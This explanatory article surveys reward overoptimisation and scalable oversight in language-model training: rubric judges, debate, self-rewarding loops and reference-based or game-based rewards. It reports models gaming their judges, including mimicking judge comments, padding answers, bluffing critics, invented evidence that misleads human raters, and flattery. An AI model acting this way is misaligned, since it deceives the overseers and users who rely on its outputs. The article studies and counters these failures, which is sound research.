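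They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. For a system that writes n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed the formula

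R(d) = d(α − βd).

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = α/β = 4.

| Outputs to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
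| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 outputs, and a developer would have to search through a very large number of outputs to lose it all. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after testing up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For RL they found a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger preference models and more training comparisons gave better results and less overoptimisation.

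The fall in quality shows that some of the judge's errors were more harmful than ordinary random noise. Suppose the judge's score were true quality plus independent random noise, both following a bell curve with the same spread. Picking high scores would partly select for luck, so each extra point of score would bring only half a point of quality on average, but quality would never fall. The more harmful errors could be, for example, very large ones on unusual outputs, and optimisation would then select those outputs.

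These experiments used very old GPT-3 models, but later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked at methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate preference model, and found that the RL formula fitted these too.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gain from optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. If K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Optimising until K is well above log M therefore adds little and risks a decline. Extra data also helps slowly. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M but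 raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results. It assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover mistakes that most human raters share.

Rubric rewards also lead to overoptimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company marked the model's answers to a separate test. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but if it were just too strict, its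 scores would be lower throughout and wouldn't start falling partway through training.

Overoptimisation can happen because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When a model started to get credit for a criterion, they had three stronger models check whether it deserved the credit. In training on medical tasks with a weak judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

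But the strong judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

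### Warning signs and remedies

A developer can look for several signs that a model is exploiting its judge:

- **The answers get longer.** After training against one of the judges in Liu and colleagues' study, 97% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training.
- **The answers become alike.** They may all open with the same kind of summary or end with the same disclaimer. Motwani and colleagues found more repeated phrases in stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, and sometimes stray words in other languages.
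- **The answers flatter the user or sound more confident** without being more accurate. A rubric that mostly checks for required content does little to discourage this. A developer can test for it by rewriting answers in a neutral tone and seeing whether their scores drop.
- **Only the training judge's score improves,** while judges from other developers see no improvement or a decline.

In real training, several of these problems tend to appear together. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit each one.

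Some remedies change the reward during training. Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the reward. Liu and colleagues use two judges, give more weight to the more confident one, and ignore outputs on which the two strongly disagree. Other developers penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

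| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | Overall quality of medical answers fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, instead of 2.26 |
| Leaving out random criteria | Yang and colleagues | Late in training, scores were up to 3 points higher in medicine and 7 in science, but still fell from their peak |
| Adding criteria one at a time, with pairwise comparison | Motwani and colleagues | A model judge preferred the stories to the starting model's 73.9% of the time, against 57.5% with a fixed rubric |
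| Two judges, ignoring disputed outputs | Liu and colleagues | HealthBench score of 0.364, against 0.339 with the best single judge |
| Penalty for length | Liu and colleagues | Answers were less than half as long, with no loss in score |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Gao and colleagues | No better than stopping training early |

The gain from using two judges may be fragile. Averaging two judges' scores gave 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone. Liu and colleagues tuned the limit on disagreement between judges using part of HealthBench itself, and slightly stricter or looser limits did worse than averaging. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

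Correcting for length addresses only one symptom of overoptimisation. In the 2024 study of direct training on preferences, this correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Developers can easily stop training early if they know when quality peaks, but the training judge's score doesn't show this. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require another judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models rated the answers highest. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop, though it doesn't show them what the rubric leaves out.

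Using several judges helps only where their mistakes differ. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, counted claims that the answer only implied, or accepted answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. Liu and colleagues warn against ignoring outputs that judges disagree on, because only one judge may have noticed a safety problem.

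## Whether a judge can recognise work better than its own

A judge's rewards can train a model past the judge's own level only if the judge correctly ranks outputs it could not have produced. Suppose a model judge writes mediocre business plans but can tell an excellent plan from a good one. Its scores will push the model being trained towards excellent plans. If it can't tell them apart, or prefers whichever sounds more confident, its scores will stop improving the model at about the judge's own level.

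Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a judge can train a model past the judge's own level on competition-style mathematics problems. They knew the answers but used only a model judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge, a small Google model, solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. The larger model in training started slightly below the judge's score and peaked above it, at 72.6%. Part of the reason is that the larger model had unused ability, since training with the true answers as the reward took it to 77.3%. With more training under the judge, the judge gave higher and higher marks while accuracy fell, and the model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own.

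### The generation-verification gap

How much a judge can help depends on the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the average score of a model's answers after a judge has filtered them, minus the average score before. In the worked example from the first section, the judge raised the share of right answers from 10% to 33%, so the gap was 23 percentage points. If the judge had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would have been zero. The definition doesn't require the judge to be able to write a right answer.

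Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each mathematics problem and judge their own answers. They measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers the judge rated highly were kept. For the smallest models, this gain was almost always zero or negative. When one model judged another's answers, the gain grew with the judge's ability and shrank as the answering model got better. A fixed judge will therefore help less as the model it trains improves.

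Some models can recognise answers that they can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this is possible for one kind of judge and demonstrates it with a small model that learned to recognise routes visiting every point in a network once, without learning to find them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. But when the researchers later changed a fact, the models accepted both the old and new answers. Davidson and colleagues also note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. Judging writing is closer to judging strategy or research, but no objective measure shows whether such a preference is right.

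Other evidence suggests that a judge's own ability does limit what it notices. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked at science problems that models solved by a shortcut, such as homing in on a number by repeated guessing instead of doing the analysis. It reports that model judges miss such shortcuts on problems they cannot solve themselves.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking is much easier than doing in almost every field. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to test a computer chip than to build one. A physicist can confirm that general relativity explains the observations without being able to invent it. Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing the work, not that it is always easy.

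John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking work is in general easier than producing it. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt. Wentworth thinks people believe that checking is easier because they have in mind problems such as equations and passwords, whose solutions happen to be easy to check. People also tend to outsource work that they can check, so their everyday experience of delegation is a biased sample.

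Christiano replies that a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. This works only if good work is available in a form the judge can follow.

Wentworth's second argument is that, in many fields, most of the difficulty lies in knowing what to ask. This applies more directly to skills like strategy. Someone who can't program can see whether a website works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that delegating work would be viable in general if checking it were easy, and identifies how easy checking is as the main source of disagreement with Christiano about AI.

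Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about deliberate deception. Wentworth points out that verifying that software is secure can be harder than writing secure software, because the checker has to rule out every possible security flaw. Christiano answers that another AI could point out the flaws, which are hard to find but easy to confirm once identified. Wentworth doubts that this is reliable, because juries often reach the wrong verdict even though lawyers expose the flaws in each other's cases.

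A judge has to meet a higher standard in training than in ordinary delegation. A reviewer who catches half of all frauds may deter most people from trying, but RL reinforces whatever the judge lets through, so an oversight that was rare at first can become common.

Proofs are the best example in support of Christiano's view, because following a proof takes far less skill than finding one. Even so, when Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before anyone found the flaw.

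An investor can check the sums in a business plan and recognise a fatal flaw, such as needing a licence that the company can't get. But a plan with no obvious flaw can still fail. Choosing between two sound plans takes much the same knowledge of customers and competitors as writing one, so the gap in difficulty between judging and writing is probably much smaller for a business plan than for a proof.

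**A research agenda** is harder still. Christiano says that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. However, an agenda's main fault may be that a different question would have been more valuable. A critic could suggest that question, but the judge would have to recognise that it was better. (The same difficulty affects safety research, which matters for the later discussion of takeover.)

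### Debate and decomposition

Researchers have proposed two ways to give a judge something easier to decide. In *task decomposition*, AI systems split a question into parts, and split those parts again, until the judge can settle each one. Whether a factory will make a profit, for example, might depend on demand, wages and the price of steel. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. If the debaters disagree only about the price of steel, the judge has to settle only that. Each debater earns its reward by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

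The alignment researcher Jan Leike writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

Both methods can fail even when every part looks manageable. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent judgments, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36% (0.95^20). A debater may also build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. And a judge who looks at a business plan one part at a time would miss that the price and the choice of customers, each sensible alone, don't fit together.

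### What the debate experiments found

In early experiments, whether debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and debate helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate the same year without hiding anything from the judge, and it did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. So at least part of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters quoting the story rather than from the judge reasoning better.

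In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model that could see everything judged whether each solution was correct. The solver either argued for its answer unopposed or faced a critic that could disagree. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

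In one of the successful pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the solver could solve 62.5%. With the critic's help, the judge told right solutions from wrong ones about as well as the critic did, and the critic was a copy of the stronger model.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct work from incorrect work and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges often summarised its argument instead of checking it. One judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Further rounds of argument added almost no benefit beyond the critic's opening statement.

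*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models as judges. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

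| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved significantly, but 57.6% is still a weak basis for a reward because guessing would have been right half the time. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. In most other settings, debate gave model judges no comparable benefit.

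Neither experiment trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did in 2026, training one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. As critic, it earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, which closed 45% of the gap to training on true answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, so a developer wouldn't have to stop training at the right moment.

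The success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critics won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. With a weaker judge, critics bluffed and invented quotations, though letting the solver reply offset much of the harm. In pairwise comparison without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

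A less adversarial format than debate might suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step, which resembles decomposition. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a few mistakes by the judge can cause a large error in what the model learns.

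### When training rewards convincing mistakes

If a judge can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training may teach the model to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. The evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

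After the model was trained, the evaluators' approval rate for its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the story questions, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after one version of the training, up from 41.0% before. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence and to select only the evidence that suited its answer.

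In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with the experiment. The software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the scoring model was never given the story at all. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story training with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the tests with people.

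In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said they hid the story from the scoring model on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to read long sources. Hiding it is a reasonable way to imitate a judge who can't check the work. But they also cut the story for the model being trained, which left it little to learn except how to sound right. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often earn approval by being correct.

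Model judges can reward convincing mistakes even when they have all the information. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with judges, nearly all at least as large as the model being trained. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, though the judges accepted more and more answers. One judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%. Another accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Rewarding correct answers rather than accepted ones raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly help the smaller one. The judges had to answer yes or no without writing their working, so a judge that reasons first might have done better.

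Rewarding a model only for changing someone's mind can have a similar effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model trained this way against a stubborn listener went from inventing about one claim per game to inventing more than six.

People's judgments can be unreliable even when nobody is training a model to exploit them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

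### When the model becomes its own judge

A better model might also be a better judge. In *bootstrapping*, developers train a model on a judge's marks, use the improved model as the next judge, and repeat. If each judge can recognise work slightly better than its own, many rounds could in principle produce a model far above the first judge's level.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. In one standard form of RL, each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Over those three rounds, the error rate falls from 40% to 4% if that answer is right, but rises from 60% to 96% if it is wrong.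 Like a majority vote, this loop can make a model more consistent, but it can't correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong.

A judge that reads each answer and looks for errors can add new information, but its advantage may not last. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap fell to zero within a few rounds of self-judging, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's ability. The answers also became less varied, which left the judge with less to choose between. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a related failure in which the rejected answers become almost as good as the preferred ones as the model improves, leaving almost nothing to learn from the difference. The paper's remedy is to take the rejected answers from the original model, which keeps the difference large and prevents training from stalling but doesn't correct the judge's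 mistakes.

Christiano proposed *iterated amplification*, which keeps the judge ahead of the model it trains by giving the judge more resources. Several copies of the latest model work on parts of a question, their combined answer trains the next model, and copies of that model form the next judge. DeepSeek's proof-writing system gained a similar advantage by checking each proof many times. Checking a research agenda many times would help less if every copy overlooked the same better research question.

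## Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones

Some researchers try to avoid the mistakes of model judges by replacing an open-ended task with a related one that has a known right answer. This helps only if a model that gets better at the new task also gets better at the original one.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

Many questions have a known answer that a simple program can't check, because people can word it in different ways. Developers often use a model judge to compare the model's answer with a *reference answer*, the one recorded in the training data. VeriFree, a method that Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, leaves out the comparison. One of its training questions asks which class of dangerous goods has a black and white label with a skull and crossbones, and the reference answer is "Class 6". Training on this question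 takes four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning but stops before giving an answer.
2. The training program inserts the reference answer at that point.
3. The program computes how likely the model was to give exactly that answer after that reasoning. This probability is the reward.
4. After eight attempts, RL makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely, with a stronger push where the reward is higher.

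In plain notation, VeriFree maximises

the average over reasoning attempts of P(reference answer | question, reasoning),

where the bar means "given". Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the model would answer "Class 6" 60% of the time. A program that checked for these exact words would give a reward of 1 in 60% of tries and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward is less noisy. The two differ if several wordings are right, such as "8/5" and "1.6", because VeriFree gives no credit for the others. When Zhou and colleagues added alternative wordings to a set of mathematics questions, however, the trained model improved only slightly.

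Researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. Without a judge, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It reached 65.9% when trained with a small model judge that compared its answers with the reference answers. With 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods did equally well. Training on these questions therefore didn't require a judge, but the questions weren't open-ended either, since the main training set included only answers shorter than seven tokens.

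This reward works poorly for long answers. Suppose the model gives each token of the reference answer a probability of 90%. A five-token answer then has a probability of 59%, but a 200-token answer has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. If better reasoning raises the probability of each token to 92%, the 200-token answer's probability rises to about one in 17 million. Both rewards are practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing from this large improvement. The logarithm of the probability changes much more, from −21.1 to −16.7.

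JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, uses this logarithm as the reward. Its real target is the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability over all the reasoning the model might write. This is hard to optimise from samples, so the simplest version of JEPO maximises

the average over reasoning attempts of log P(reference answer | question, reasoning),

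which can never be higher than the target. If two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 50% and 2%, the logarithm of the average is −1.35, while the average of the logarithms is −2.30. A better version narrows this gap by averaging the probabilities of several attempts before taking the logarithm. JEPO also trains the model directly to give the reference answer after whatever reasoning it wrote.

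Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three kinds of mathematics data, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models. On problems with short answers, it did about as well as RL with a rule-based check. In the second set, at least 40% of the questions had answers that a program could not reliably check. JEPO did slightly better than ordinary RL on this set when a model judge helped grade the test, but ordinary RL improved faster on the answers that a program could grade. On the third set, which consisted of proofs, JEPO made the model better at predicting the reference proofs in the test set than ordinary training on written proofs did. Nobody graded proofs that the model wrote itself, so this result doesn't show that it got better at proving things.

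Researchers disagree about which reward is better. Zhou and colleagues object that JEPO pushes the model towards the reference answer even when the reasoning is bad. If the model reasons its way to 7 apples and the right answer is 6, JEPO still trains it to write "6" after that reasoning. When they tried JEPO on their own questions, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. On a cleaner set of mathematics problems JEPO worked, scoring 83.0% on one test against 84.6% for VeriFree. But *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rewards like VeriFree's made no progress on long answers, and that only the logarithm worked in every setting. Even the logarithm did no better on long answers, which make up most of open-ended work, than *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate the reference answers.

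Other designs make the reward less sensitive to exact wording. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If four tokens each have a probability of 90% and a fifth, an unexpected synonym, has 1%, the product is below 1% but the average is 72%. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends reference-based rewards to open-ended writing and reports better results than supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data.

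Whether a reference answer limits the model to human level depends on the question. If the question has one right answer, the model can reach it through reasoning that may be better than any person's. People may also know an answer that they could not have worked out, such as the result of an experiment. But suppose a model has to plan a company's expansion, and the reference is an expert's plan to start in Germany. If the model's reasoning shows that Poland would be more profitable, that reasoning makes the expert's plan less likely and earns a lower reward. The model is then limited by the skill of the person who wrote the reference instead of the skill of a judge.

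### Choosing between two answers

For many open-ended requests, developers have no single reference answer but do have records of which of two answers people preferred. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned about 20,000 such records into questions with a checkable answer. Their method, VMR-RLVR, shows the model a request and both answers in random order. The model reasons about which answer is better and chooses one. A program then gives it a reward of 1 if its choice matches the record and 0 otherwise.

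The model practises judging answers, but the aim is for it to write better ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on these choices, its responses became very short. They therefore added a small number of ordinary writing requests, scored by a preference model, and gave this part of the reward a weight of 0.1. So the method still uses a learned judge, but much less.

The table compares VMR-RLVR with RL that used only the preference model. It gives average scores on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following, most of which use model judges.

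| Starting model | Before training | Preference model only | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 14 billion parameters | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning model, 8 billion parameters | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Model not trained to reason, 14 billion parameters | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

Nearly half of the larger reasoning model's advantage over the preference model came from one benchmark. The two methods also used different requests, and when Zhang and colleagues gave them the same ones, the advantage fell from 3.3 points to 1.75. The extra preference data alone doesn't explain the result, because training the larger model directly to favour the preferred answers in the same pairs raised its score only to 33.8. Learning to explain a choice seems to have taught the model something it could use in its own writing, at least if it already knew how to reason. The experiment did not compare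 the models with human writers.

The check in VMR-RLVR is exact, but it only tests whether the model agrees with the label. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a model with perfect judgment would earn 90% of the available reward, and a model that had learned the labellers' mistakes could earn more. The labels also cover only the answers in the collection. If the best business plan in the data is good but not excellent, the model gets no practice at telling good plans from excellent ones. It can do so only if what it learned from weaker plans still applies.

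Better labels would raise this limit. If a developer had pairs of business plans that companies had carried out in similar conditions, the label could record which plan made more money instead of which one an expert preferred. Such pairs would be rare, and luck would make some of the labels misleading.

### Playing a game with a hidden role

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, use neither reference answers nor preference labels. Their method, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?, in which one player secretly has different information from the rest. (Researchers also use such games to test strategic skill.) To train a model to write summaries, the program runs the game with five copies of it:

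1. Four players, the civilians, receive a complete report. The fifth, the spy, receives the same report with 20% of the text hidden.
2. Every player writes a summary.
3. Every player reads all five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. The program, which knows who the spy is, rewards each correct vote.
5. Writers lose reward when their summaries attract votes.

The writers' rewards add up to zero. If S is the number of votes for the spy, C the number for a particular civilian and A the average number per civilian, then

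spy's reward = −β(S − A)

civilian's reward = β(S − A)/4 − λ(C − A),

where β sets the strength of the contest between the spy and the civilians, and λ the strength of the contest among civilians. Suppose both are 1, and the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two. A is then 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The suspected civilian gets −0.875 and the other three get 1.125 each. Because the spy has the harder job, the program then subtracts the usual reward for each role, so that a spy can earn a positive signal by doing better than spies usually do.

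The program trains the voters until they are right about 90% of the time, then trains the writers until the voters are wrong about 40% of the time, and repeats. In a version of the game for mathematics, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on one test from 68.2% to 79.5%. When Wang and colleagues trained only the writers, the score levelled off at about 72%, because the fixed voters could no longer tell good work from slightly better work.

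They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o compare each model's outputs from before and after training. A win rate of 50% for the trained models would mean no improvement.

| Task | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, average of five benchmarks | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Stories, WritingPrompts | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| Creative writing, WritingBench | 75.1% | 78.1% |

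Ten doctoral students also ranked writing by the smaller model without knowing which version had produced it. They preferred the trained version 80% of the time on WritingPrompts and 85% on WritingBench. This is good evidence of real improvement, but the starting models were small, and nobody compared their writing with that of skilled authors.

SpyRL still relies partly on judgment. The program can check whether a vote is correct, but not whether a civilian's summary deserved the votes it received. In the story game, voters get rubric-like instructions to look for shallow, clichéd or badly constructed writing. Unlike an ordinary model judge, though, the voters keep learning from whether their votes were correct, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In 100 games of each kind, writers who received more votes tended to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower.

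In principle, this game removes the limit set by human examples, since the voters improve along with the writers and nobody has to write a better summary than the model's. But it only rewards summaries that look as if their writer had read the whole report. If all five players correctly vote for the spy, every civilian gets the same reward, however good its summary is. The spy can also earn reward by inventing plausible details about the parts it hasn't read. The published scores measure overlap with reference summaries and overall preference, so they don't directly show whether spies did this.

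The game could also favour conventional stories, because its instructions tell voters that the civilians' stories will probably resemble one another. Wang and colleagues' results don't suggest that this was a serious problem, since novelty was among the qualities that improved most, but it would matter more for strategy or research. Suppose a developer had five players write research proposals and hid some of the evidence from one of them. The votes would then test whether each proposal used all the evidence, and a proposal that did could still ask an unimportant question.

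### How to choose a method

Tang and colleagues advise developers to use a good rule-based check if one exists, because a check can accept many correct answers while JEPO aims at one. They also tried using the check whenever at least one attempt passed it and JEPO otherwise. This mixture learned about as fast as ordinary RL on checkable answers and did better on the rest.

When the answers are short and known but hard to match by rule, VeriFree is a good first choice, because it performs about as well as a judge and doesn't need a second model. For long reference answers, supervised fine-tuning is worth trying first, since the more complicated methods may not beat it. VMR-RLVR makes sense for a model that already reasons well, if the developer has thousands of comparisons from people whose judgment is worth copying. SpyRL suits tasks such as summarising, where hiding part of the input reliably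 makes the work worse.

A model judge is still the most practical option when the developer can describe good work but has no reference answers, no trustworthy labels and no useful information to hide from the model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in medicine and science, rewards based on a rubric work better than rewards based on a judge's overall impression.

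The cost of a judge is unlikely to decide whether developers train with games or rubrics. Wang and colleagues compared SpyRL with training on rubric rewards from GPT-4o and found little difference, with SpyRL winning 48 to 49% of comparisons. GPT-4o's marking cost about $900, which a company could easily afford. A company can also correct a rubric when it finds a fault, whereas changing what a game rewards may mean designing a new game. SpyRL won 56 to 59% of comparisons when the rubric rewards came from a weaker judge, so it is more attractive to developers without a strong one.

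## Whether training on mathematics and code improves judgment elsewhere

*Transfer* is improvement on untrained tasks caused by training on others. If transfer were strong, developers could train models on mathematics and code, where rewards are accurate and easy to compute, and the models would also get better at advice and strategy. Developers might then not need a way to check judgment at all. People who expect AI's success in mathematics to carry over to AI research are also relying on some transfer.

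### What would have to carry over

The hope is that RLVR teaches habits that are useful outside mathematics, such as planning before starting, checking intermediate results, and backtracking when an approach fails. Someone planning a company's expansion, for example, needs to lay out the options, notice when two assumptions conflict, and start again if they do.

Training on mathematics and code should greatly improve a model's judgment elsewhere if that judgment is poor mainly because the model reasons carelessly, and if the model applies the same habits to every subject. It should help little if good judgment depends on things that mathematics doesn't teach, such as knowing how customers behave or which consideration matters most. Checking is also easier in mathematics. A model can catch a wrong sum by calculating it a second way, but when it checks its prediction that a competitor will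 cut prices, it may rely on the same mistaken beliefs that led to the prediction.

Habits can also spread to questions where they do harm. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe this mathematically by treating an answer as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that work on a training problem more likely, and the change spreads to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. In the simplest case,

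change in log-odds on the new question = c × change in log-odds on the training problem,

where c measures the similarity, and the log-odds of a strategy with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose training raises the chance that a model uses exact calculation on a mathematics problem from 50% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 9. On a business question with c = 0.5, the same training multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, or 3. If the model used to calculate on that question 20% of the time, it now does so 43% of the time. This is an improvement if the question requires calculation, but if it requires weighing vague evidence, the model now chooses the right strategy 57% of the time instead of 80%.

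### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

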